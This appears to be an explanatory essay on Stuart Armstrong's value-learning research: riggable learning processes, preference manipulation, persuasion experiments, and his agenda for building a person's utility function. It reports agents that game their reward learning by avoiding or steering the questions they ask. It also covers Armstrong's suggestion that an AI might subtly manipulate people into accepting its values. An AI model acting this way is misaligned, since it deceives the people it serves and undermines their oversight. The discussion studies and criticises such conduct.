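Armstrong and colleagues tested the remedy in a small simulated grid, with money one step north of the agent and a stethoscope one step south. The father stood one square west and the mother two squares east, and each move carried a penalty of 0.1. The standard agent gave both careers equal weight until it asked a parent, then adopted the first answer it received. The counterfactual agent used the answer it would have heard if it had walked to the mother. The table shows both agents' scores, measured by the mother's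 answer.

| What the parents will say | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once: 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father and follows his answer: 2.45 | Asks the mother and follows her answer: 5.0 |
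| The same answer, but unknown | Asks the father and follows his answer: 5.2 | Asks the father and follows his answer: 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but has to visit her before her answer counts. In the second, it also knows the answer but avoids the question, because without an answer it can still give the money half credit and value its own behaviour at 4.9.

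### Who supplies the fact?

The mother's answer is correct in these experiments only because the experimenters chose walking to her as the default. If they had chosen walking to the father, his answer would have been correct.

An uninfluenceable learning process needs some fact that fixes the reward function. A person's settled view can be that fact. But someone who would let communist reporters in only if first asked about American reporters has two possible answers, and the designer has to decide which one counts. Using the answer this person would have given if the AI had never existed does not avoid the decision, because that answer would also depend on the order of the questions. Armstrong's dilemma therefore has a technical solution, but when values are underdefined, it requires the designer to stipulate an answer that the AI cannot change.

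Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it is running. To avoid this, designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including exactly what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent", and could not easily correct their mistakes later.

### Which changes count as learning?

Fixing people's values in advance could also prevent them from changing their minds for good reasons. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, argues that people have to change their values because they keep meeting situations they have no view on. In one example, Clara thinks of honesty as not saying false things, and later extends it to not misleading people in other ways. She could instead have refined it by deciding which white lies are acceptable, so Ammann counts this as a genuine change in her values rather than the discovery of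 a value she already had.

On this view, people settle many of their underdefined values as they live, and an AI that held them to their present answers would interrupt that process. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate change. But if Clara's values could have developed in either direction, a capable AI could also have chosen the direction for her. So we need some way to tell legitimate influence from manipulation.

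*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to doubt that a formal model can do this by itself. In its main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would now rate each showing at −100, but he would rate each at +100 once he believed the theories. No policy is best by both sets of ratings. If the system scores each step by Bob's view at the time, converting him comes out ahead from the third step, after one score of −100 and two of +100. A commenter on Armstrong's 2017 post had recommended a standard much like this, that the world should always move towards what the beings alive at the time value.

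Using Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out sceptical. If he starts out believing the theories, the system keeps him believing them, even if he later changes his mind. An AI with a fixed target can also still change people. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An AI serving his initial ambition would push him into that life and so change what he wants. The AI cannot alter what his initial ambition was, so the learning process can be uninfluenceable even though the AI changes Derek.

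Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Under the most cautious standard, an AI may act only if the result scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have, so in Bob's case it does nothing.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence seems desirable. If we replaced the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that Bob dreads but would come to love, many people would want the system to go ahead. The numbers are the same in both cases, so somebody has to judge whether the influence is desirable. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people usually manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of how to do it.

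One could look instead at how the change happens. In *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, including Armstrong, separate permissible preference change from manipulation. They say we should consider people's meta-preferences (preferences about what to prefer) and their preferences about how their preferences form. Someone might welcome a music course but object to subliminal advertising, even if both would leave them with the same taste in music.

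Franklin and colleagues use a test from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, which counts an influence as manipulative if it does not engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. The test seems right in many cases, but they note that giving priority to calm, informed reflection is itself a meta-preference, and that people may feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. In 2017 Armstrong expected most people's views on such questions to be even more open to random influence than their ordinary opinions, because they had not considered them. If he is right, an AI that asks people which influences they accept could influence their answers too. A designer can still forbid lying or causing addiction, and probably should, but those rules would also be normative assumptions.

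### Experiments on AI influence

So far, the argument has been about what an AI would have reason to do. Several experiments in 2026 tested how much current AI systems can influence people.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured people's values directly. The researchers asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas and to fill in part of a standard values questionnaire after each one. For the second dilemma, 150 of them first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the rest read a fixed AI-written text. The researchers had told the models to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values.

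Compared with the readers, people who talked to a model moved towards personal rather than social values by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the change was in self-enhancement values such as achievement and power. By the next dilemma, the difference had almost disappeared. The conversations took a few minutes longer than the reading, so extra time may explain part of the effect. As in the reporters survey, a small change of context altered which values people put first. The result does not suggest that their lasting values changed.

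Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied deliberate persuasion. Their 53 participants in Hong Kong rated how immoral acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. When it argued for stricter judgements, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 at the follow-up among the 47 people who returned. Ratings of acts that participants had discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed.

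These were judgements of particular cases, which are closer to values than most political opinions are, and the change lasted. But the study was small, and the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. The neutral comparison does little to rule it out, because its average was already near the middle.

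The largest of these experiments measured opinions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people discuss British policy questions with an AI or a human persuader, and compared them with people who had a neutral chat. Among those who also answered a later survey, the AI initially moved agreement by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, and human persuaders moved it by 7.3. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect was 1.9 points, and the human effect was no longer detectable.

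People can change their opinion of a policy without changing their values, because they have learned something about its consequences. Such learning may explain much of this effect, since the AI's advantage seemed to come from making more factual claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than elite debaters they had coached. However, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart, so some of the change in opinion probably didn't come from learning.

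## How would Armstrong construct a person's values, and what must be chosen?

If people have no settled view on many questions, an AI built to serve them has to use values that somebody has partly constructed. In June 2019, Armstrong published a research agenda on LessWrong for constructing such values. The proposed method would produce a utility function for one person at one moment, giving each possible state of the world a number for how good it is by that person's standards. A "state" can include the past, because people have preferences such as not speaking ill of the dead.

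In 2018 Armstrong complained that people were trying to construct human values too elegantly. Hedonic utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and pain, gives an answer in every case but ignores most of what people care about. The many papers on the trolley problem cover one small question very thoroughly. Armstrong wanted an "adequate" method that covers everything tolerably well, even if parts of it are arbitrary.

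### From partial preferences to a utility function

Armstrong would first find a person's partial preferences. Each one belongs to a mental model and compares situations along one dimension while holding the rest constant. In the Future of Life Institute's September 2019 podcast interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, he gave the example of someone who would rather go to the cinema with a friend than without. The person's mental model contains the film, themselves and the friend, and almost nothing else in the universe affects the comparison. Each partial preference also has a weight, which measures how strongly the person feels.

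Finding these preferences raises the problem of unlabelled neurons from the poker example, which philosophers call symbol grounding. Armstrong would test each guess about what a pattern in the brain stands for. If the guess is hunger, the pattern should help predict that the person will eat. If it appears only during sex, the guess is wrong. The 2018 theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only behaviour. But Armstrong says that counting these comparisons as the person's values is itself a normative assumption.

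People have only a few partial preferences in mind at any moment, so the AI works out how a person would answer "one-step hypotheticals", which are short questions about imagined situations. Keeping the questions short guards against manipulation, because a long description could create the preference it was supposed to reveal. Armstrong also removes the AI's incentive to influence the answers, as in his work on uninfluenceable learning. Because values change, he uses only the answers the person would give at about one time.

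The answers still cover very few of the situations that could arise, so the AI groups similar preferences and extends each group to every situation. A fear of being mugged in an alley might become a general dislike of violence and theft. This is how the agenda handles underdefined values. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that these are the hardest of the four kinds of mess. His example is an elected leader who starts acting like a dictator. People think they should resist tyranny but accept election results they dislike, and this case involves both.

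Next, the AI puts the preferences on a common scale, multiplies each by its weight and adds them up. This is meant to deal with contradictory values. Armstrong thinks two preferences are rarely exact opposites, so the total usually favours a compromise. For instance, an altruist with murderous urges could do charity work and play violent online games.

Finally, meta-preferences change the weights. If someone wants to be more generous, their generous impulses count for more. Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the whole procedure to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot has a meta-preference that only preferences about the bins should matter. This meta-preference is strong enough to cancel the robot's preferences about objects on the conveyor belt, which have little weight. A weak meta-preference need not overrule a strong preference.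 To avoid circularity, each meta-preference can affect only preferences ranked below it. Armstrong has no full solution for preferences that refer to themselves, such as a wish that all simple meta-preferences count for less.

### Bacon, slimness and surgery

Armstrong's 2018 example is a person who likes bacon, wants to be slim and has never thought much about liposuction. He assumes that the surgery costs nothing and lets the person eat bacon and stay slim. The person will be against the surgery if a description of it begins "lazy people can cheat by", but won't mind it if the description begins "efficient people can optimise by".

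He gives no weights, so suppose that bacon has a weight of 40, slimness has 60, and avoiding surgery has 50 after the first description and 0 after the second.

| Option | Surgery described as cheating | Surgery described as optimising |
|---|---|---|
| No bacon | 60 | 60 |
| Bacon without surgery | 40 | 40 |
| Bacon with surgery | 40 + 60 − 50 = 50 | 40 + 60 − 0 = 100 |

The person should give up bacon according to the first description and have surgery according to the second. One-step hypotheticals don't prevent this, because both descriptions are short.

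The AI could ask about surgery in many different ways and average the answers, as in the toy model. If nine in ten descriptions put the person off, the average weight is 45, so bacon with surgery scores 55 and loses to giving up bacon. But the robot in the toy model also has a meta-preference for subtracting the standard deviation from each weight, so that unstable answers count for less. The standard deviation here is 15, which reduces the weight to 30, so bacon with surgery scores 70 and wins. Few people have a view on which method is right, and somebody also has to decide which descriptions to include in the average.

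### What the facts leave open

| What has to be chosen | Armstrong's default | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a preference | Comparisons in the person's mental models | The person's choices, or their deeper drives |
| The time window | A moment, or a short period around it | An average over years |
| Extreme or unfamiliar cases | Reduce their weight | Accept whatever the person firmly believes |
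| Preferences about one's own identity | Avoid losing too much on any of them | Add them up like other preferences |
| The power of meta-preferences | They change weights according to their strength | They always win |
| Idealising the person | Correct factual mistakes only | Use the values they would reach after long reflection |

A short time window gives too much importance to passing urges, while a long one leaves more room for drift and manipulation. Armstrong's 2018 version used the weights a person was expected to have in the future. If the bacon lover was expected to give up dieting and stop caring much about being slim, the weight of slimness might fall from 60 to 30, and eating bacon without surgery would then score higher than giving up bacon. The 2019 version starts from what the person wants now.

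Armstrong gives extreme cases less weight because the ideas people use to judge them may no longer fit. He imagines a race of people who are bred to want to be slaves but don't enjoy being slaves. Slavery as we know it depends on coercion, and people usually get some enjoyment from what they want, so our ordinary judgements conflict here. He would give such cases less weight even if the person felt certain about them. He also thinks we should avoid futures where our moral categories break down, since they seem more likely to contain a great loss than a great gain.

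Identity preferences are about what sort of person one is. Wanting to understand black holes oneself is an identity preference, while wanting somebody to understand them is a preference about the world. Armstrong thinks identity preferences are more fragile than preferences about the world, so he suggests combining them by taking a smoothed version of their minimum. Suppose one life satisfies two identity preferences at levels 9 and 1, and another satisfies both at level 4. Adding the levels favours the first life by 10 to 8, but taking the minimum favours the second by 4 to 1.

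Armstrong refuses to idealise people because he thinks doing so could destroy much of what they value. Very simple preferences are easy to make consistent, so a process that aims at consistency may throw away the complicated ones. He illustrates this with an imaginary version of himself who keeps wanting to be more compassionate. Each change looks like an improvement to this Armstrong, who comes to value insects as much as humans, then rocks as much as humans, and finally gets rid of humans because they damage mountains.

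The agenda corrects factual mistakes. If someone wants to date a particular person because they wrongly expect it to make them happy and respected, the AI should aim for happiness and respect and steer them away from the relationship. But the agenda doesn't correct bad values. A bigot's utility function will be bigoted unless the bigot has meta-preferences against bigotry.

### Would different choices all avoid disaster?

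Armstrong doesn't claim that his defaults are uniquely right. He hopes that any reasonable set of choices would produce an acceptable result, and says that if a small change to the procedure led to disaster, something would be wrong with the whole approach. He illustrates this with mixtures of total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism, which divides that total by the number of people. A powerful AI might create very different worlds from a 50–50 mixture and a 45–55 one, but someone roughly torn between the two theories should not find one world acceptable and the other disastrous.

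This is plausible for small changes in weights, such as five percentage points, but some of the choices in the table are much bigger. One is whether to keep or remove a bigot's hatreds, and the people the bigot hates could reasonably call keeping them a disaster. Armstrong leaves open how to combine different people's utility functions, although he suggests first removing any wish for others to suffer.

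It is also hard to define a disaster. If the utility function combines everything a person cares about, there seems to be no other standard to judge it by. Armstrong answers that some of our concerns are about the result as a whole and don't fit into partial preferences, so designers should keep a short list of checks. Choosing those checks gives the designers' values a further role.

Armstrong also argues that an AI could avoid the worst outcomes even with a rough approximation of the utility function. For example, an AI might consider ending all close relationships because they sometimes cause pain. We can easily see that most people would hate this, so a very intelligent AI should see it too. A reader asked how we could know that the ideal procedure captures what we care about. Armstrong replied that he had devoted much of the agenda to arguing that it does, but that more research was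 needed.

### Can an AI extend our concepts?

Another reader objected to Armstrong's claim that standard machine learning should be able to generalise partial preferences into full ones. The reader valued positive conscious experiences but had no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one, and thought this case needed philosophy instead. Armstrong answered that the problem belongs under symbol grounding, and agreed that machine learning could not yet solve it.

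Moving the problem to an earlier step doesn't make it easier. In a similar exchange in the comments on *A theory of human values*, a reader asked whether, if the philosopher William MacAskill works out his values by doing philosophy, the AI has to learn how to do philosophy too. It probably does, since it would otherwise have to freeze his values at whatever point he had reached.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* criticises the plan for having too many parts designed by hand. In image recognition, large models trained with a lot of computing power did better than systems built from human ideas about how vision works. Armstrong replied in the Future of Life Institute interview that image recognition researchers could check their results against the right answers. Nobody has the right answers for a person's values, so more data can't show whether a method oversimplifies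 them.

Another objection in the same critique is to the use of meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them. This seems a serious problem for the agenda, which relies on meta-preferences to correct its defaults. Ranking meta-preferences prevents some circular reasoning but doesn't make them wise.

### Is a utility function the right target?

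Armstrong wants a utility function mainly for stability. Someone might swap chocolate mousse for cherry pie, cherry pie for maple pie, and maple pie for mousse again. People usually notice the circle and stop, but where they stop depends on the order of the offers. Armstrong expects preferences like these to drift and to lose value for no good reason. He would rather settle them deliberately at the start.

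Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that some values have no common scale. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If the options were equally good, adding a hundred dollars to one would decide the choice, but many people would still be undecided. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have such gaps in their preferences. They conclude that a utility function can at best approximate human preferences, and they deny that a rational agent needs one.

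Armstrong says that a utility function can represent almost any preferences, even a wish for one's preferences to depend on the order of events. But where a person has a gap in their preferences, there is nothing to represent, so the procedure has to supply a preference. He accepts this because the agenda is meant to supply missing preferences. The disagreement is about whether to fill every gap in advance or leave some for the person to settle later. His argument from stability is a reason to fill gaps that would otherwise make someone's choices go in circles, but a weaker reason to decide today whether a person should emigrate.

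Kaj Sotala argued in 2020 that Armstrong's agenda seeks values at the wrong level of the mind. He sees conscious opinions as strategies chosen by a deeper learning process, so the reporters survey shows people changing their strategies rather than their values. In an example he calls silly, someone who feels unsafe unconsciously associates cheesecake with safety and asks an AI to fill the world with cheesecake. The AI does so, but the person still feels unsafe.

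Armstrong's rule about factual mistakes might handle this case. If the AI recognised the hidden belief that cheesecake brings safety, it would aim for safety instead. Sotala's proposal doesn't make the target better defined either. He suspected that the deeper process might have even less definite values than the conscious mind, or none. A reader replied that favouring the deeper process was also a normative choice, and that as a conscious person they didn't much care about its values.

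### Would people accept the result?

Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he expected people to reject almost any set of values an AI gave them, just because an AI had produced it. He considers this a reasonable meta-preference. His procedure can't satisfy it, though, because the person would prefer whichever procedure the AI had not used.

Armstrong suggests letting people help with the construction, so that they feel the result is theirs. He also suggests that, if we were confident the utility function was safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. A reader pointed out that people who discovered this would trust the AI less and rebel more. The suggestion also fits badly with a plan designed to stop the AI from manipulating people while it learns. Involving people seems much better, although their answers will depend partly on how the AI involves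 them.

Armstrong's other main worry was that people want to keep improving morally. A fixed utility function can allow for moral change that is really factual learning, as when someone becomes an anarchist after discovering that anarchism makes people flourish. He did not know how to allow for other kinds of moral change without letting values drift at random.

He gave the agenda a 10 percent chance, or slightly better, of leading to safe AI, and a 95 percent chance of producing some ideas that would be very useful for other approaches.

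### Concept extrapolation

By 2022 Armstrong had moved to Aligned AI and was working mainly on how to extend concepts to new situations. In an interview that September, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he described an AI that learns from pictures in which every smiling face appears with the word "happy" and every other face with the word "sad", so the face and the word always agree. If the AI then meets a smiling face with the word "sad", it has to work out whether it was meant to go by the face or the word. Aligned AI had published a benchmark that tests whether a system can produce both interpretations.

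Armstrong thought that finding a good candidate interpretation of our values was harder than choosing between candidates. An AI that is unsure whether we want happy people or videos of happy people has already finished the harder task. It could then ask somebody, or try to do reasonably well under both interpretations. Armstrong regarded asking as a temporary solution for systems less intelligent than we are.

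Some concepts can develop in more than one direction. The everyday idea of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how hot things feel. Legal equality came from a mixture of feelings about fairness, and Armstrong thinks people starting again from those feelings might build something quite different. He told AXRP there is no "true essence of human value" for an AI to find, so there is no theoretical guarantee that the process will succeed or that it will fail.

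The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked Armstrong how an AI would rule out absurd candidates for a person's values. Someone who wants a large bank balance might always want it to be large, or might want it to be large only until the Bitcoin blockchain (a digital record that keeps growing) reaches a certain length, and small afterward. Both preferences fit everything the person has done so far, but once the blockchain reaches that length, no compromise can satisfy both. Armstrong replied that nothing in the person's life suggests such a reversal, and that people's meta-preferences count against it. Programmers could also forbid sudden reversals.

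He admitted that programmers make value judgements when they write such rules, sometimes without noticing. Clickbait means something that attracts readers without being good for them, so a programmer who writes a filter that treats list articles as clickbait is judging what is good for readers, even though the filter looks purely technical.

*Value generalisation 2*, a 2026 LessWrong post, describes a similar research programme and returns to the problem of wording. Plato is said to have defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes to have responded by holding up a plucked chicken. The post's author instead told a Claude model that Diogenes was holding a small, pale fellow by the neck and arguing that the fellow was too stupid to be human. The model concluded that the fellow was clearly human and did not ask whether he might be a chicken. This was a single informal trial, and the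 description was designed to mislead. But an AI that constructs someone's values will also depend on descriptions. In the surgery example, it would have to judge whether "cheating" or "optimising" was the fairer word.

Armstrong hopes to build AI systems that notice when a situation is unfamiliar and work out which of its features matter. These systems would start from a few chosen values, including keeping people informed and in control, and extend them to new situations. A designer who started from people's comfort instead would get a different system, even if it extended its values just as skilfully.
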